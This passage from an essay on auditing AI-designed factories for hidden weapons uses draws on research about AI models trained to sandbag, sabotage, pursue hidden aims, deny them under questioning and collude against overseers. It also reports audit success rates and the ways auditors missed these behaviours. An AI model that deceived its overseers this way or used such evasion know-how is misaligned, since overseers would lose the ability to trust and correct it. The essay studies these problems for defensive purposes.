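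Other industries have had milder versions of this for years. In 2018 General Motors and Autodesk showed a car-seat bracket that software had redesigned as one piece instead of eight. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system control part of a chemical plant for 35 days. In 2023 the team behind A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, reported that the lab had made dozens of new materials with little human help, though other chemists disputed how many were really new. In all three projects, people had designed the surrounding equipment and could explain it.

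These cases fall far short of a plant designed mostly by AI. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines AI systems designing and running factories, warehouses and data centres, and calls that world quite different from the present one.

Software is much further along than factories. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The figure is self-reported, and a person can steer a change without understanding it. For example, a manager can ask for a faster program, check that it is faster and never learn why. Still, people took part in most changes even in a field where AI is very strong. Factories will probably lag behind software because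 they are slower and more expensive to change.

### Too many decisions to read

A design may be opaque because it contains too many decisions to review, even if each one is understandable. Suppose an AI system designs a chemical plant with 50,000 recorded decisions, and an engineer needs 20 minutes to understand each one. A full review takes about 16,700 hours, or ten people working for a year. A large company could manage that once. But if the system then revises 2 per cent of the decisions every week, reviewing the changes takes another 333 hours a week, or eight or nine full-time reviewers for as long as the plant runs.

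Combinations of design decisions are even harder to check, because 50,000 decisions form about 1.25 billion pairs. A spare reactor may make sense as a backup and an extra pipe may make sense for cleaning, but together they might let the plant make something its operator has not declared.

Large human projects have the same problem. Drexler observes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that people built spacecraft that reached the Moon although no single person understood everything about them. They divided the work among teams, and somebody could explain each part. A company can deal with volume in much the same way by hiring more reviewers, asking for better summaries and checking samples. This approach fails only if the AI changes the design faster than the reviewers can read, in which case the company can slow the changes.

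### Designs that work for unfamiliar reasons

Some designs remain puzzling however long a reviewer studies them, because they work for reasons that engineers don't recognise. In the classic example, from the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a small area of a reprogrammable chip. The algorithm began with random configurations, kept the ones that did best and varied them over thousands of generations. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using at most 100 of the chip's cells and without a clock, which an engineer would normally use to measure time.

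The circuit worked, but it did worse when Thompson disabled some cells, even though those cells had no wired path to the output. It also did worse when Thompson moved the same configuration to another part of the chip. The circuit was apparently using physical quirks of that particular piece of silicon, of a kind that digital designers try to suppress. Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later took measurements that explained much of its behaviour, but not all of it. An auditor with only the wiring diagram would have had little chance of understanding the circuit, since the diagram left out the physics it relied on.

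Optimisers now design useful radio parts that are hard to understand. Engineers traditionally build a chip's passive structures, which shape a signal without amplifying it, from familiar coils, capacitors and lines. An optimiser can instead divide the space into a grid and choose which tiles to fill with metal until the simulated design meets the specification. An 18-by-18 grid allows 2³²⁴, or about 10⁹⁷, patterns, and the results look like QR codes. Zhou and Sengupta (2026), in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, write that these structures are known to work but that few people have studied how. If one performs badly after manufacture, engineers have no established way to find out why.

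Zhou and Sengupta tested whether a language model could supply the missing explanation. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 each layout as text, along with reference data on simple shapes but no calculator or simulator. The model had to describe an equivalent circuit, meaning a set of ordinary components that would behave the same way, and predict the layout's electrical behaviour. The 22 layouts were eight optimised designs, five random patterns, eight hand-drawn loops and a straight line.

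The model traced the connections correctly in all 22. For the optimised designs, its predictions had an average error of 0.30, compared with 0.76 for a fixed guess that ignored the layout. Error is measured as distance on a Smith chart, a standard plot of how a circuit reflects a signal. Most of the error came from the equivalent circuits rather than the model's arithmetic. Without the reference data on simple shapes, the error rose to 0.47.

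The model was less accurate at estimating the frequency each optimised part was designed for. Its estimates were within 15 per cent for all three parts designed for 80 GHz, but ranged from 55 to 90 GHz for the five designed for 40 GHz. In those five cases, it identified the connections correctly but got an important part of the function wrong.

The prompt falsely described the random metal patterns as the work of an optimiser. The model's average error on them was only 0.15, so by this measure it explained them better than the designed patterns. Any such pattern has some equivalent circuit, so a good account of how something behaves is not evidence that anyone intended it to behave that way.

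Explanations in familiar terms can also repeat common mistakes. For one loop, the model predicted that the signal would nearly cancel out at two frequencies, the same two that an idealised textbook calculation predicts, but the full simulation showed only one.

The model's repairs of failed designs are better evidence that it had understood something real. Zhou and Sengupta gave it seven optimised designs that had failed their specifications. It improved all seven and brought five within specification, using at most five simulations for each design and changing at most twelve of the 324 tiles. The simulation results also guided the edits, so the model's explanations do not account for all of the improvement. The researchers tested the repairs only in simulation, not on manufactured chips.

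Later analysis recovered part of the reasoning in both examples, which suggests that unfamiliar designs may become understandable with more research. Owners may also be able to avoid some unfamiliar designs. One of the papers that *K-TRAIL* cites advertises a "controllable architectural style from classical to non-intuitive" for amplifiers. If that approach worked for whole plants, a regulator could ask for the classical version, and the owner could measure the loss in performance.

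### Purposes that someone hides

More reviewers and better science help much less when the designer, or somebody directing it, hides a purpose. The owner might ask an AI system to design a fertiliser works that could switch to making nerve agent within a week, and to leave that ability out of the documents. The AI system might also pursue an aim that its users never gave it.

Concealment needs its own remedy because a random sample that finds honest mistakes will probably miss a hidden purpose. If 1 per cent of the 50,000 decisions contain honest mistakes, a random sample of 1,000 should include about ten. But if a hidden purpose depends on only five decisions, the chance that the sample includes any of them is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent. Even if it does, the reviewer may see nothing wrong, because somebody chose those decisions to look innocent.

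Results can also be misleading without anyone intending to deceive. Christiano has described machines that each search for plans whose outcomes people will later judge to be good. The outcomes then look good by the standards people apply, whatever is happening out of sight. If such machines designed a plant, its documents might be persuasive because the machines had selected for persuasiveness.

The other two kinds of opacity also make concealment easier. An unexplained pipe stands out in a conventional fertiliser works, but it would attract little attention in a plant where nobody could explain half the pipes.

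### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells the best-known story about incomprehensible industry, which concerns a whole economy. In the story, companies adopt software that can do a manager's job, and those that automate less fall behind. Automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and precision manufacturing begin to trade mostly with one another, until this "production web" needs nothing from outside. The firms sell people plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they are doing harm. Eventually they use up farmland, water and other things that people need to survive.

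Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, banks are too slow for the firms, which switch to digital currencies. Without ordinary payment records, "little human insight can be gleaned from auditing the companies". In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand regular reports on what the firms spend and how the spending serves their objectives. But countries with looser rules attract the firms and their economies boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence.

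Audits fail for different reasons in these two versions. A record-keeping law would help if payment records are missing, but better auditors would make no difference if governments try to attract business by giving up their power to demand reports.

Critch blames competitive pressure to produce, which pushes the economy in the same direction no matter which firm takes which step. An auditor who checks plants one at a time might find a believable purpose at every plant in the web and still miss that direction, just as a visitor could have heard an honest and harmless account at many of the workshops in Khan's network.

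In the discussion that followed the post, Christiano thought the story left out its main mechanism. A firm whose AI systems served its shareholders could automate fully, join the same trades, produce just as efficiently and still pass the proceeds on to them. The story doesn't explain why the goal of serving shareholders would disappear if all the machines had it. Christiano also asked why a loyal automated chief executive would not explain to the board what was happening. On this view, the main problem is that the firms' AI systems don't do what their owners want, and the owners are confused as a result.

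Critch replied that boards would give up the explanations themselves. Regular meetings keep the automated executive close to the board's wishes, but they slow the firm down. When competitors stop holding them, the board stops too, although every board would prefer that they all continued. Christiano answered that a system that drifts from its owners' wishes unless they keep checking it is a central example of the misalignment that alignment research is trying to prevent.

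The disagreement depends partly on how much it costs a firm to keep people informed. Christiano argued that firms can serve human ends with little competitive disadvantage. He estimated that if the average party reinvests 99 per cent of its income and another reinvests 95 per cent, the second party's share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the share falls only to 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 69 per cent of its original size.

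However, explanations may slow a firm down. A board that takes a week to understand a decision could lose a deal to a rival that decides in a minute, and Critch's firms win by being fast. That seems plausible for trading and negotiation, but less so for building a chemical plant, which takes years, so a week of questions would hardly matter.

### The case that AI designs are easier to inspect

In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, Drexler argues that AI design need not be opaque. The report describes a possible AI design service that would discuss the client's wishes, turn them into a rough concept, and turn the concept into a technical specification. It would then generate candidate designs, simulate them and score them against the specification. Human engineers organise their work in much the same way. Drexler expects specialised modules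 to be useful partly because they make faults easier to locate and functions easier to see. He also proposes that AI systems report a design's risks and possible failures to both users and regulators.

In a later essay, Drexler argues that a task such as building a factory should be divided among several AI systems rather than given to a single opaque one. Some models would propose plans and others would criticise them. Separate systems would carry out limited steps within a budget, and independent monitors would check the results. The plans would have to be in a form other systems could act on, so they would exist outside the model that produced them. People could often read them too, and could reject any plan that was poorly explained.

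An auditor could learn more under this arrangement than at a human-designed plant. The inspectors in Iraq had to track down the engineer who had set the tolerances for the rocket tubes. An AI design service could record, for every tolerance, the simulation that justified it and the rejected alternatives. An auditor could then change one part, rerun the simulation and see whether the declared purpose still explained the original choice. Human designers seldom record that much, and they forget, retire or are ordered to keep quiet. This claim extends Drexler's argument, and nobody seems to have measured these advantages at a working plant.

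The records would be only as accurate as the simulations they rely on. *Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (2026) warns that its AI method for designing circuit boards is still subject to simulation error, and that users still need expert review, manufacturing checks and physical tests. An ordinary digital simulation would not have reproduced Thompson's circuit, because it would have left out the chip's quirks.

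Written plans may also be dishonest. A commenter on *the open agency model* objected that a written plan is never enough, and that engineers must also examine what happened inside the AI system as it produced the plan. Drexler relies more on the structure around the system. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, diverse competitors, critics and monitors make it hard for AI systems to collude. This defence is probably strong if the systems really differ, but it would be much weaker if a company used copies of one model in every role, since they might all overlook the same thing.

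Firms may also not want modular designs. The report for the Future of Humanity Institute treats the degree of integration as a matter of convenience, with transparency as one consideration. When a specification gives transparency no weight, an optimiser can blend the work of several coils and lines into one patch of metal, as in the pixelated radio parts. If blended factories were cheaper, competition would favour them unless customers, insurers or regulators insisted on modules.

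Drexler explicitly presents this work as an analysis of what people could choose to build, not a prediction. For a plant, they would have to make much of that choice while the AI systems are still designing it. The owner must save the simulations and rejected alternatives then, because an auditor may be unable to reconstruct them years later.

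## Whether end-use inference would work on AI-designed production

Officials and inspectors rely on several assumptions about harmful equipment, and their methods would work on an AI-designed plant only as far as those assumptions hold there. Nobody seems to have listed these assumptions together, so the five below are reconstructed from how officials and inspectors reason.

1. Harmful and harmless purposes leave different physical traces.
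2. The auditor knows which harmful designs to look for.
3. Harmful uses need inputs that are scarce, or at least countable.
4. Independent sources can contradict the owner's declaration.
5. Hiding a purpose costs the designer more than finding it costs the auditor.

AI design could undermine these premises through volume (there are too many decisions to read), unfamiliarity (designs work for reasons engineers don't recognise) and concealment (the owner or the AI system hides a purpose). An auditor can sometimes manage without one of the premises. In Iraq, for example, inspectors could work out how much growth media was missing before they knew what Al Hakam had made.

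### Whether different purposes leave different traces

An AI designer could avoid many of the oddities that made inspectors suspicious of Al Hakam. If an owner wanted a fertiliser works with a hidden second use, the designer could copy a real works and remove every feature that differed.

An experiment on AI models suggests that this kind of imitation is effective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute in which one team trained models to sandbag, or do worse on tests than they could, and another team tried to identify them. Models that had learned to copy the answers of a real, weaker model were harder to detect than those that had learned from instructions to underperform.

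But a copy can't stay perfect once the harmful use begins. The sandbagging models performed better when given a password, and a plant that switches to making nerve agent will have different products and waste. The first premise is therefore stronger for evidence of use than for drawings, which may look innocent until the switch.

The traces also have to stand out. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three AI models to sabotage work at the AI company Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts of test conversations. It nearly always described the sabotage correctly in its notes on individual transcripts, but exposed only one of the three saboteurs in its overall reports. A researcher found the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

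In this case, volume made the traces harder to find but didn't remove them. Unfamiliarity was a more serious problem, because the two harmless models also behaved oddly. If those two models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released models, the saboteurs would have been immediately identifiable from their scores.

The same could happen with factories. Suppose that half of disguised weapons plants and 5 per cent of ordinary fertiliser works have an unexplained pipe (the figures are invented). Finding such a pipe multiplies the odds of a weapons purpose by ten. If 40 per cent of harmless AI-designed works also have one, finding it multiplies the odds by only 1.25.

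### Whether the auditor knows what to look for

Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for sequences that code for proteins of concern, such as toxins, much as licensing officers compare goods with a control list. These companies have already had to deal with AI-redesigned versions of those proteins. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested the screening software on such variants, and it failed to flag thousands of them.

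The researchers worked with four DNA-synthesis companies on software updates, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary of the study. The trade publication GlobalSpec reports that the updated software caught about 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. Because "thousands" is a count and 97 per cent is a rate, the two results don't show how much detection improved. The variants were computer predictions, and it is unclear how well the proteins would work in reality.

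The update suggests that auditors can keep up with redesigns of known harms, provided someone tests the screening before an enemy does. New harms are more difficult to screen for. The Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, quoted an expert who said that the software screens for known proteins of concern, and that predicting which future synthetic proteins will be dangerous remains a significant challenge.

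Experience with AI models also shows that auditors depend heavily on knowing roughly what to look for. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) gave auditors pairs of similar models, one of which had a hidden fault. For language models, they concluded that effective methods generally needed a hint about the fault. In one round, the auditors discovered that a model had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter, but only after a strong hint. In one exception, the auditors extracted a model's hidden instructions without a hint.

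A factory auditor could list harms instead of designs. For example, inspectors can test a plant's product for nerve agent without knowing every way to make it. This works for harms that somebody can name and measure, but Critch's production web sells ordinary goods, and no test of a single product would reveal the danger.

Unfamiliarity is therefore the main threat to this premise. The updated screening suggests that concealment is a smaller threat when the harm is already on a list. The number of parts hardly matters, because software can check every part against a list.

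### Whether harmful uses need countable inputs

Controls on materials work because the makers of some weapons have few alternatives to the controlled materials. An AI system that searches thousands of possible processes might find one that uses common chemicals instead. Auditors could run the same search to learn which common materials to monitor, but weapons makers could use the results as instructions.

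Physics limits these substitutions. A uranium bomb needs uranium whatever its design, and a plant that produces a tonne of anything has to take in at least a tonne of material. An auditor can weigh lorries at the gate without understanding anything inside the plant, so the number of design decisions doesn't affect this check.

A network of plants could still hide a harmful activity from the count by spreading it thinly. The fertiliser works that uses 1,000 tonnes of acid a year has a measurement error of about 22 tonnes, so if 100 such works each diverted 5 tonnes, no single balance would show it. Adding the balances together could reveal the diversion if the errors are independent. The combined error would then be 22 × √100 = 220 tonnes, compared with 500 tonnes of missing acid. If no acid were diverted, a gap that large would appear only about 1 per cent of the time.

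The auditor would need to see all 100 balances, and the errors would have to be independent. If every works used the same model of flow meter, and that model read 0.5 per cent too high, honest works would also seem to be missing 500 tonnes.

Countable inputs are thus useful against harms that need a lot of one material, but much less useful against harms that need only a little or that an unfamiliar process can cause with ordinary supplies.

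### Whether anyone can contradict the owner

Iraq could not alter a British company's sales files, but in an automated supply chain the same AI system might write the supplier's invoice, the carrier's log and the customer's receipt. The three would then agree because they came from one source, so an auditor would learn little from comparing them.

Having a different AI system check the designs might not solve the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* that sufficiently advanced systems could cooperate against people even if their aims differed. The designing system could offer the checking system a share of the gains, and could hide the offer in the design, where only the checker would notice it. The argument applies to systems that can reason about each other's code well enough to trust such a bargain, so it doesn't show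 that any two AI tools would collude.

Auditors can avoid much of this risk by using sources outside the network. A public weighbridge measures a lorry's load independently of the invoice, and the electricity company has its own meter. These sources can show that a plant used too much power, but not why.

Unfamiliar designs do little harm here, because an auditor can check an owner's account of a machine against sales records even if neither the seller nor the auditor understands the machine. Frequent changes can cause false alarms. If an AI system changes a plant every week, records kept honestly will disagree because some are out of date.

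### Whether checking is easier than designing

The fifth premise is part of a long-running dispute about AI. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky argues that people can't judge the plans of a much more capable AI system by inspecting them, because the system considers options that people wouldn't and its plans take effect in a world that people only partly understand. People could foresee all of a plan's effects only if the system were much weaker than they are in that field. A system that understood its situation could also deceive people by choosing what to show them.

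The essay illustrates this with an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century could have looked at a correct design for one and still not understood why the air came out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they didn't know.

Christiano thinks that Yudkowsky is probably wrong and too confident, and that checking is much easier than producing in nearly every field of research and development. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training AI for tasks without exact answers, gives a general reason, which is that a designer has to search a vast number of possibilities, whereas a checker can examine the one the designer found. The thirteenth-century observers could have held a hand in front of the air conditioner and felt that it worked.

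John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disagrees with Christiano in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, using ordinary household items as evidence. He expects that anyone who researched one at random, such as a keyboard or a refrigerator, would usually find it worse than it should be in ways the buyer hadn't noticed. Manufacturers have no reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. Wentworth expects people who delegate work to AI to have the same trouble, since they won't know what to pay attention to.

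Readers objected that a buyer needs a product that is good enough, not the best possible one. One reader said that learning more about popular products had mostly revealed hidden merits. Another pointed out that complex physical objects are probably much harder to check than mathematical proofs, which is a problem for anyone auditing a factory. Wentworth's examples are also impressions rather than measurements, and a proper test of the claim would require expensive research into many products.

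A refrigerator can also be poor without being dangerous. Wentworth's argument shows how faults survive when nobody looks for them, but an auditor is looking. It applies better to faults the auditor doesn't know to look for. For example, engineers around 1930 could easily check that chlorofluorocarbons worked as refrigerants, but chemists didn't propose until 1974 that these gases could damage the ozone layer.

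The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. Checking that a plant makes good fertiliser is easier than designing the plant, as Christiano's view implies. Checking that it has no harmful second use means searching through everything else it could do, so the auditor loses the advantage of having only one candidate to examine. A hidden use may be easy to demonstrate once somebody finds it, but no single test can show that the plant has none.

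Take again a plant with 50,000 design decisions, five of which serve a hidden use. For a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the five in a random sample, the auditor has to read a share *f* of the decisions, where

1 − (1 − *f*)⁵ = 0.95, so *f* ≈ 0.45.

That is about 22,500 decisions, or 7,500 hours at 20 minutes each. If a tip about what to look for narrows the search to 1,000 decisions, the auditor can read them all in 333 hours.

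AI reviewers could do the reading for far less money, so volume is a smaller threat. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says that deciding whether a reported bug is real is much easier than finding it, so an AI critic can search for bugs and leave the final judgement to a person. But *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI in science, finds that AI systems are better at producing work that looks like research than at verifying it. This suggests that AI critics may not keep up with AI designers, though it doesn't refute Christiano, since producing something that looks right is easier than producing something that is right.

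### Blind audits of hidden aims

Researchers have measured how well auditors find a deliberately hidden purpose. In these blind audits, one team trains an AI model to have a secret aim or habit, and others try to discover it.

In 2025, Anthropic had four teams audit a model whose hidden aim was to exploit known errors in the system that had scored its answers during training. The model had also learned not to reveal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that success depended heavily on samples of the training data. The team without this data failed.

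Anthropic then gave AI agents the same task in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Sheshadri and colleagues later built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and tested which tools helped an AI agent identify the behaviour. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested auditors on material closer to a plant's design records. A researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly and produced twelve sabotaged versions, and auditors had to find the deliberate flaws in the records.

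| Audit | Who searched | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first audit, 2025 | Four teams | Training data for three teams, none for the fourth | Three teams found the aim |
| Anthropic's agents, 2025 | AI agents | Conversation, training data, tools for reading the model's internals | 13% of single runs succeeded, 42% with many runs combined |
| Taylor and colleagues, 2025 | One team of three or four people | Conversation and internals, then also retraining | 1 of 5 models classified correctly, then 2 of 5 |
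| Treutlein and colleagues, 2026 | One person with an AI agent | Test transcripts | 5 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026 | AI agents | Conversation, with or without an extra tool | 35.5% of runs with conversation alone, 58.0% with the best tool |
| Shenoy and colleagues, 2026 | 25 people with AI help | Full records, and permission to rerun experiments | 17% of chances to identify a flaw fully taken |

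These success rates can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. The one perfect score came from tests on models that had not learned to hide their sabotage. Sheshadri and colleagues' agents did worst on the models trained most effectively against confessing, succeeding in an average of 22.2 per cent of runs. The agents were allowed ten guesses each, which made success easier, but they ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger auditors might do better. Anthropic's 42 per cent may be too high because the company used the same puzzle to develop and test its agents.

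False alarms were also a serious problem. Taylor and colleagues' auditors spent up to 160 person-hours on the first phase and wrongly judged all three harmless models to be sandbagging. In the second phase, training a sandbagging model on a single correct example restored its full performance. The same training also improved some harmless models, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that the more promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get.

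Shenoy and colleagues' auditors were barely better than chance at telling sabotaged research from honest research. A flag from them multiplied the odds of sabotage by only about 1.6, so if 1 per cent of projects were sabotaged, about 1.6 per cent of flagged projects would be. Auditors who found one flaw could still miss others. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified one major flaw, but none found the other two.

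The best AI auditor, Claude Fable 5.1, fully identified 32 per cent of the flaws, although it couldn't run experiments. Reading the whole record was evidently not enough to recognise its flaws. Combining several people's reports helped considerably, but nobody found any part of 16 of the 33 flaws.

These results count against the fifth premise, but they don't settle it. The saboteur had much more time than the auditors, who had 90 minutes for projects that could take up to two weeks. The saboteur also knew the honest result in advance, which a real one might not. No study in the table compares the total resources needed to hide something with the total needed to find it.

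### Why a model is not a factory

The experiments probably make auditing look too easy in one respect. An auditor can copy an AI model, ask it the same question a thousand times and restart it from exactly the same state. A chemical works can't be copied or reset this way, and each test takes time and materials and may damage something.

The experiments make end-use inference look too hard in another respect. A model's aim can be hidden in billions of numbers, with no physical supplies or waste to inspect. A factory has to obtain materials and ship or store its products, so inspectors can use material balances and outside records, which have no close counterpart in most of these experiments.

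The hidden aims were also artificial, since researchers put a specific behaviour into each model and knew the right answer. A factory's harmful purpose may lie with a customer or in the combined effect of many plants, so the factory itself may have no hidden feature for an auditor to find. The success rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often factory audits would succeed. They are better evidence that a competent deceiver can defeat auditors who have good access.

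### Who knew, when an AI chose the part

Under export law, it matters what a person knew about an item's end use. If an AI system gives a fertiliser works' pumps a lining that resists chemicals the declared process doesn't use, the knowledge of several people could be relevant. The discussion of each person below extrapolates from existing rules.

An owner who asked for a hidden second use knows about it, even if an AI system drew the plans, so the law can treat this owner like any other buyer who lies. The owner's instructions to the AI system may be better evidence of intent than officials usually have, because someone who orders a machine from a human engineer can explain its real purpose in an unrecorded conversation.

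An engineer who approved the design without asking about the lining is a harder case. Ignoring a warning about the lining in the AI system's summary might count as knowledge under the American rules, which cover conscious disregard of facts. If the only warning was one of 50,000 log entries, it would be hard to say the engineer was aware of a high probability of anything. A company can be responsible for what its employees know, but it is unclear whether a court would also hold it responsible for what is in a log nobody read.

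The company that developed the AI system may know what the system can do in general but not have heard of this fertiliser works, and the pump supplier knows even less.

If the AI system chose the lining for an aim that nobody gave it, all these people can honestly say they didn't know, and investigators have no one like Tahir to question. The only record of the aim might be in the AI system's own reasoning. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs wrote about its hidden goal while deciding what to do. Such reasoning is useful evidence about why something happened, but it doesn't satisfy a legal test that requires a person to have known.

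Regulators can avoid having to prove intent in two ways. They can control capability, so that the lining needs a licence whatever anyone intended. They can also extend to plants the European rule on informing exporters, so that an owner is responsible once an authority has given notice. A broad control on capability would burden many harmless plants, and the notice rule would work only after the authority had discovered a problem.

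Houkes and Vermaas's theory leaves open whether an AI system can construct and communicate a use plan. If it can, its records may show what the lining is for. Even if it can't, an auditor can ask what the lining does in the plant, which is usually the more urgent question for preventing harm.

### Logs, simulations and a designer that answers questions

Complete design logs could give an auditor evidence that weapons inspectors rarely get, including who asked for each change. The auditor would still have to recognise which evidence is important, and Shenoy and colleagues' auditors missed most of the flaws even with detailed records.

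Simulations are more promising because an auditor can run new cases on them. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested similar access on 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They put one flaw in each of 24 models and left the other eight unchanged. GPT-6 Astra could see only the models' predictions for patients it invented, but it found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. A program written for the task found all 24 flaws, though the researchers knew which kinds of flaw to look for when they wrote it.

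GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports the researchers could check, 60 per cent failed the test set in advance. Most of these described real features that were too small to pass, but 15 per cent of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. An auditor with a good simulation may therefore find nearly everything but spend most of their time working out what matters.

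A plant would be harder to search than these models, which had 25 inputs each. Sixty valves, each open or closed, have 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations. At a million simulations a second, trying them all would take about 36,500 years. Even a very large number of tests could miss a hidden use that needs one particular combination, unless the auditor had some idea of where to look.

The simulation also has to match the plant. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a paper on checking AI-produced research, distinguishes between a claim, the artefact tested and the test's verdict. A reliable tool gives the correct verdict on the artefact, but doesn't show that the artefact matches the claim. A simulation may correctly show that a digital fertiliser plant can't make nerve agent, while the real plant has a pipe that the simulation left out.

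The third advantage is that an auditor can question the designer. The auditor can put questions to fresh copies of an AI system and compare the answers, whereas human witnesses remember earlier questions and can prepare for the next ones. Unusual methods of questioning can also help. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, which an AI agent with ordinary tools rarely discovered. When the agent had a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model often invented users from Anthropic, and the agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

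Answers to direct questions were much less reliable. Many of the models admitted their hidden behaviour until the researchers trained them not to. When the researchers adjusted models' internal workings to make them more honest, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents' success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent. An auditor should treat an AI designer's denial or confession as a lead to check against the plant.

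The verdicts in this table are judgements about how far each premise would hold for an AI-designed plant.

| Premise | Main threats | Lesser threats | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different purposes leave different traces | Unfamiliarity, concealment | Volume, which buries traces without removing them | Fairly strong for actual use, weak for drawings |
| The auditor knows what to look for | Unfamiliarity | Concealment of known harms; volume | Holds for harms on a tested list, fails for new ones |
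| Harmful uses need countable inputs | Unfamiliar processes that use common materials | Concealment by spreading small amounts; volume has no effect | Holds for harms that need a lot of a particular material |
| Independent sources can contradict the owner | Concealment across linked AI systems | Volume, through outdated records; unfamiliarity has little effect | Holds if the auditor has measurements from outside the network |
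| Hiding costs more than finding | Concealment, unfamiliarity | Volume, if AI reviewers can read everything | Unproven, and doubtful against a competent deceiver |

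## How an audit of an AI-designed plant could be carried out

Suppose that AI systems have designed a plant whose declared purpose is to make industrial pumps. It has 10,000 distinct parts, counting every machine, pipe, valve and control program in the plant but not the parts of the pumps it sells. Five of them also have an undeclared function, which is to let the plant make casings for uranium centrifuges, as the workshop in Shah Alam did. The auditors don't know this. The five are:

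- an ordinary lathe, which cuts pump housings and can cut casings as well;
- a clamp for long, thin-walled tubes, which no pump contains;
- a balancing machine, which spins pump impellers (the wheels that drive the liquid) to check that they run smoothly, but can turn far faster than any pump;
- a coolant pipe with a branch, missing from the drawings, that leads to a storeroom;
- a transformer large enough to power a second production line in that storeroom.

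The audit described here is a proposal. Some of its steps have precedents in nuclear inspection and in the auditing of AI companies, but the tests by removal, replacement and reconstruction are extrapolations. The five parts illustrate what each step can find, so the number that the auditors catch does not show how well a real audit would do.

### A register of parts

The owner first gives the auditors a register with one line for each part, listing what the part does, which declared output it serves, who or what chose it, and which alternatives the designer rejected. At 20 minutes a line, writing 10,000 lines would take about 3,300 hours, or a year's work for two people, though much of the text could come from the AI system's design logs.

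Nuclear inspection starts from a similar document. Countries under IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of checks on civilian nuclear material, complete a questionnaire about the purpose, capacity and layout of each nuclear plant. Inspectors then compile an "essential equipment list" of what the declared operation needs, as Durst, Metcalf and colleagues (2009) explain in *Report of the Workshop on Nuclear Facility Design Information Examination and Verification*. A current form from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, the *Critical and Sub-Critical Facilities Design Information Questionnaire* (2026), has a box for the purpose of the facility as a whole, whereas the pump plant's register would have one for every part.

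By reading the register, auditors can find blank lines, contradictions and parts that serve no declared output. Reading alone won't expose a competent lie, such as the entry that lists the clamp as a holder for long pump shafts. The register is useful mainly because it commits the owner to 10,000 statements that auditors can test. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, similarly builds audits of AI companies around verifying or falsifying the developer's own claims.

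The register also needs lines for groups of parts. The clamp, the lathe and the balancing machine are unremarkable individually, but together they can hold, cut and balance a tube. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents on audits that examine how the components of AI systems work together. It cites a finding that over 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI target the model, while only 3 per cent target the full system. Aircraft makers have to test the whole system for system-level faults, and the same would apply to a factory.

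### Balancing metal and electricity

Once the plant is running, auditors can draw up a material balance like the one that exposed Iraq's missing growth media. Suppose 2,000 tonnes of metal arrive in a year, measured with an error of 1 per cent, or 20 tonnes. Two thousand casings weighing 3 kg each would use only 6 tonnes, so a balance for all metal would not reveal them.

A separate balance for each alloy is much more sensitive. If the casings need an aluminium alloy and the pumps use only 30 tonnes of it a year, a 1 per cent error is 0.3 tonnes, so an extra 6 tonnes would be obvious. The owner could escape this check by making the casings from the same alloy as most of the pumps.

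Electricity records may help if they are hourly. A heavy load at 2 a.m. needs an explanation if the declared shifts end at 10 p.m., but it would attract no attention in an automated plant that runs all night. Neither electricity records nor a material balance can reveal a capability that nobody has used yet, because on the day the plant opens it has made no casings and all the metal is accounted for.

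### The removal test

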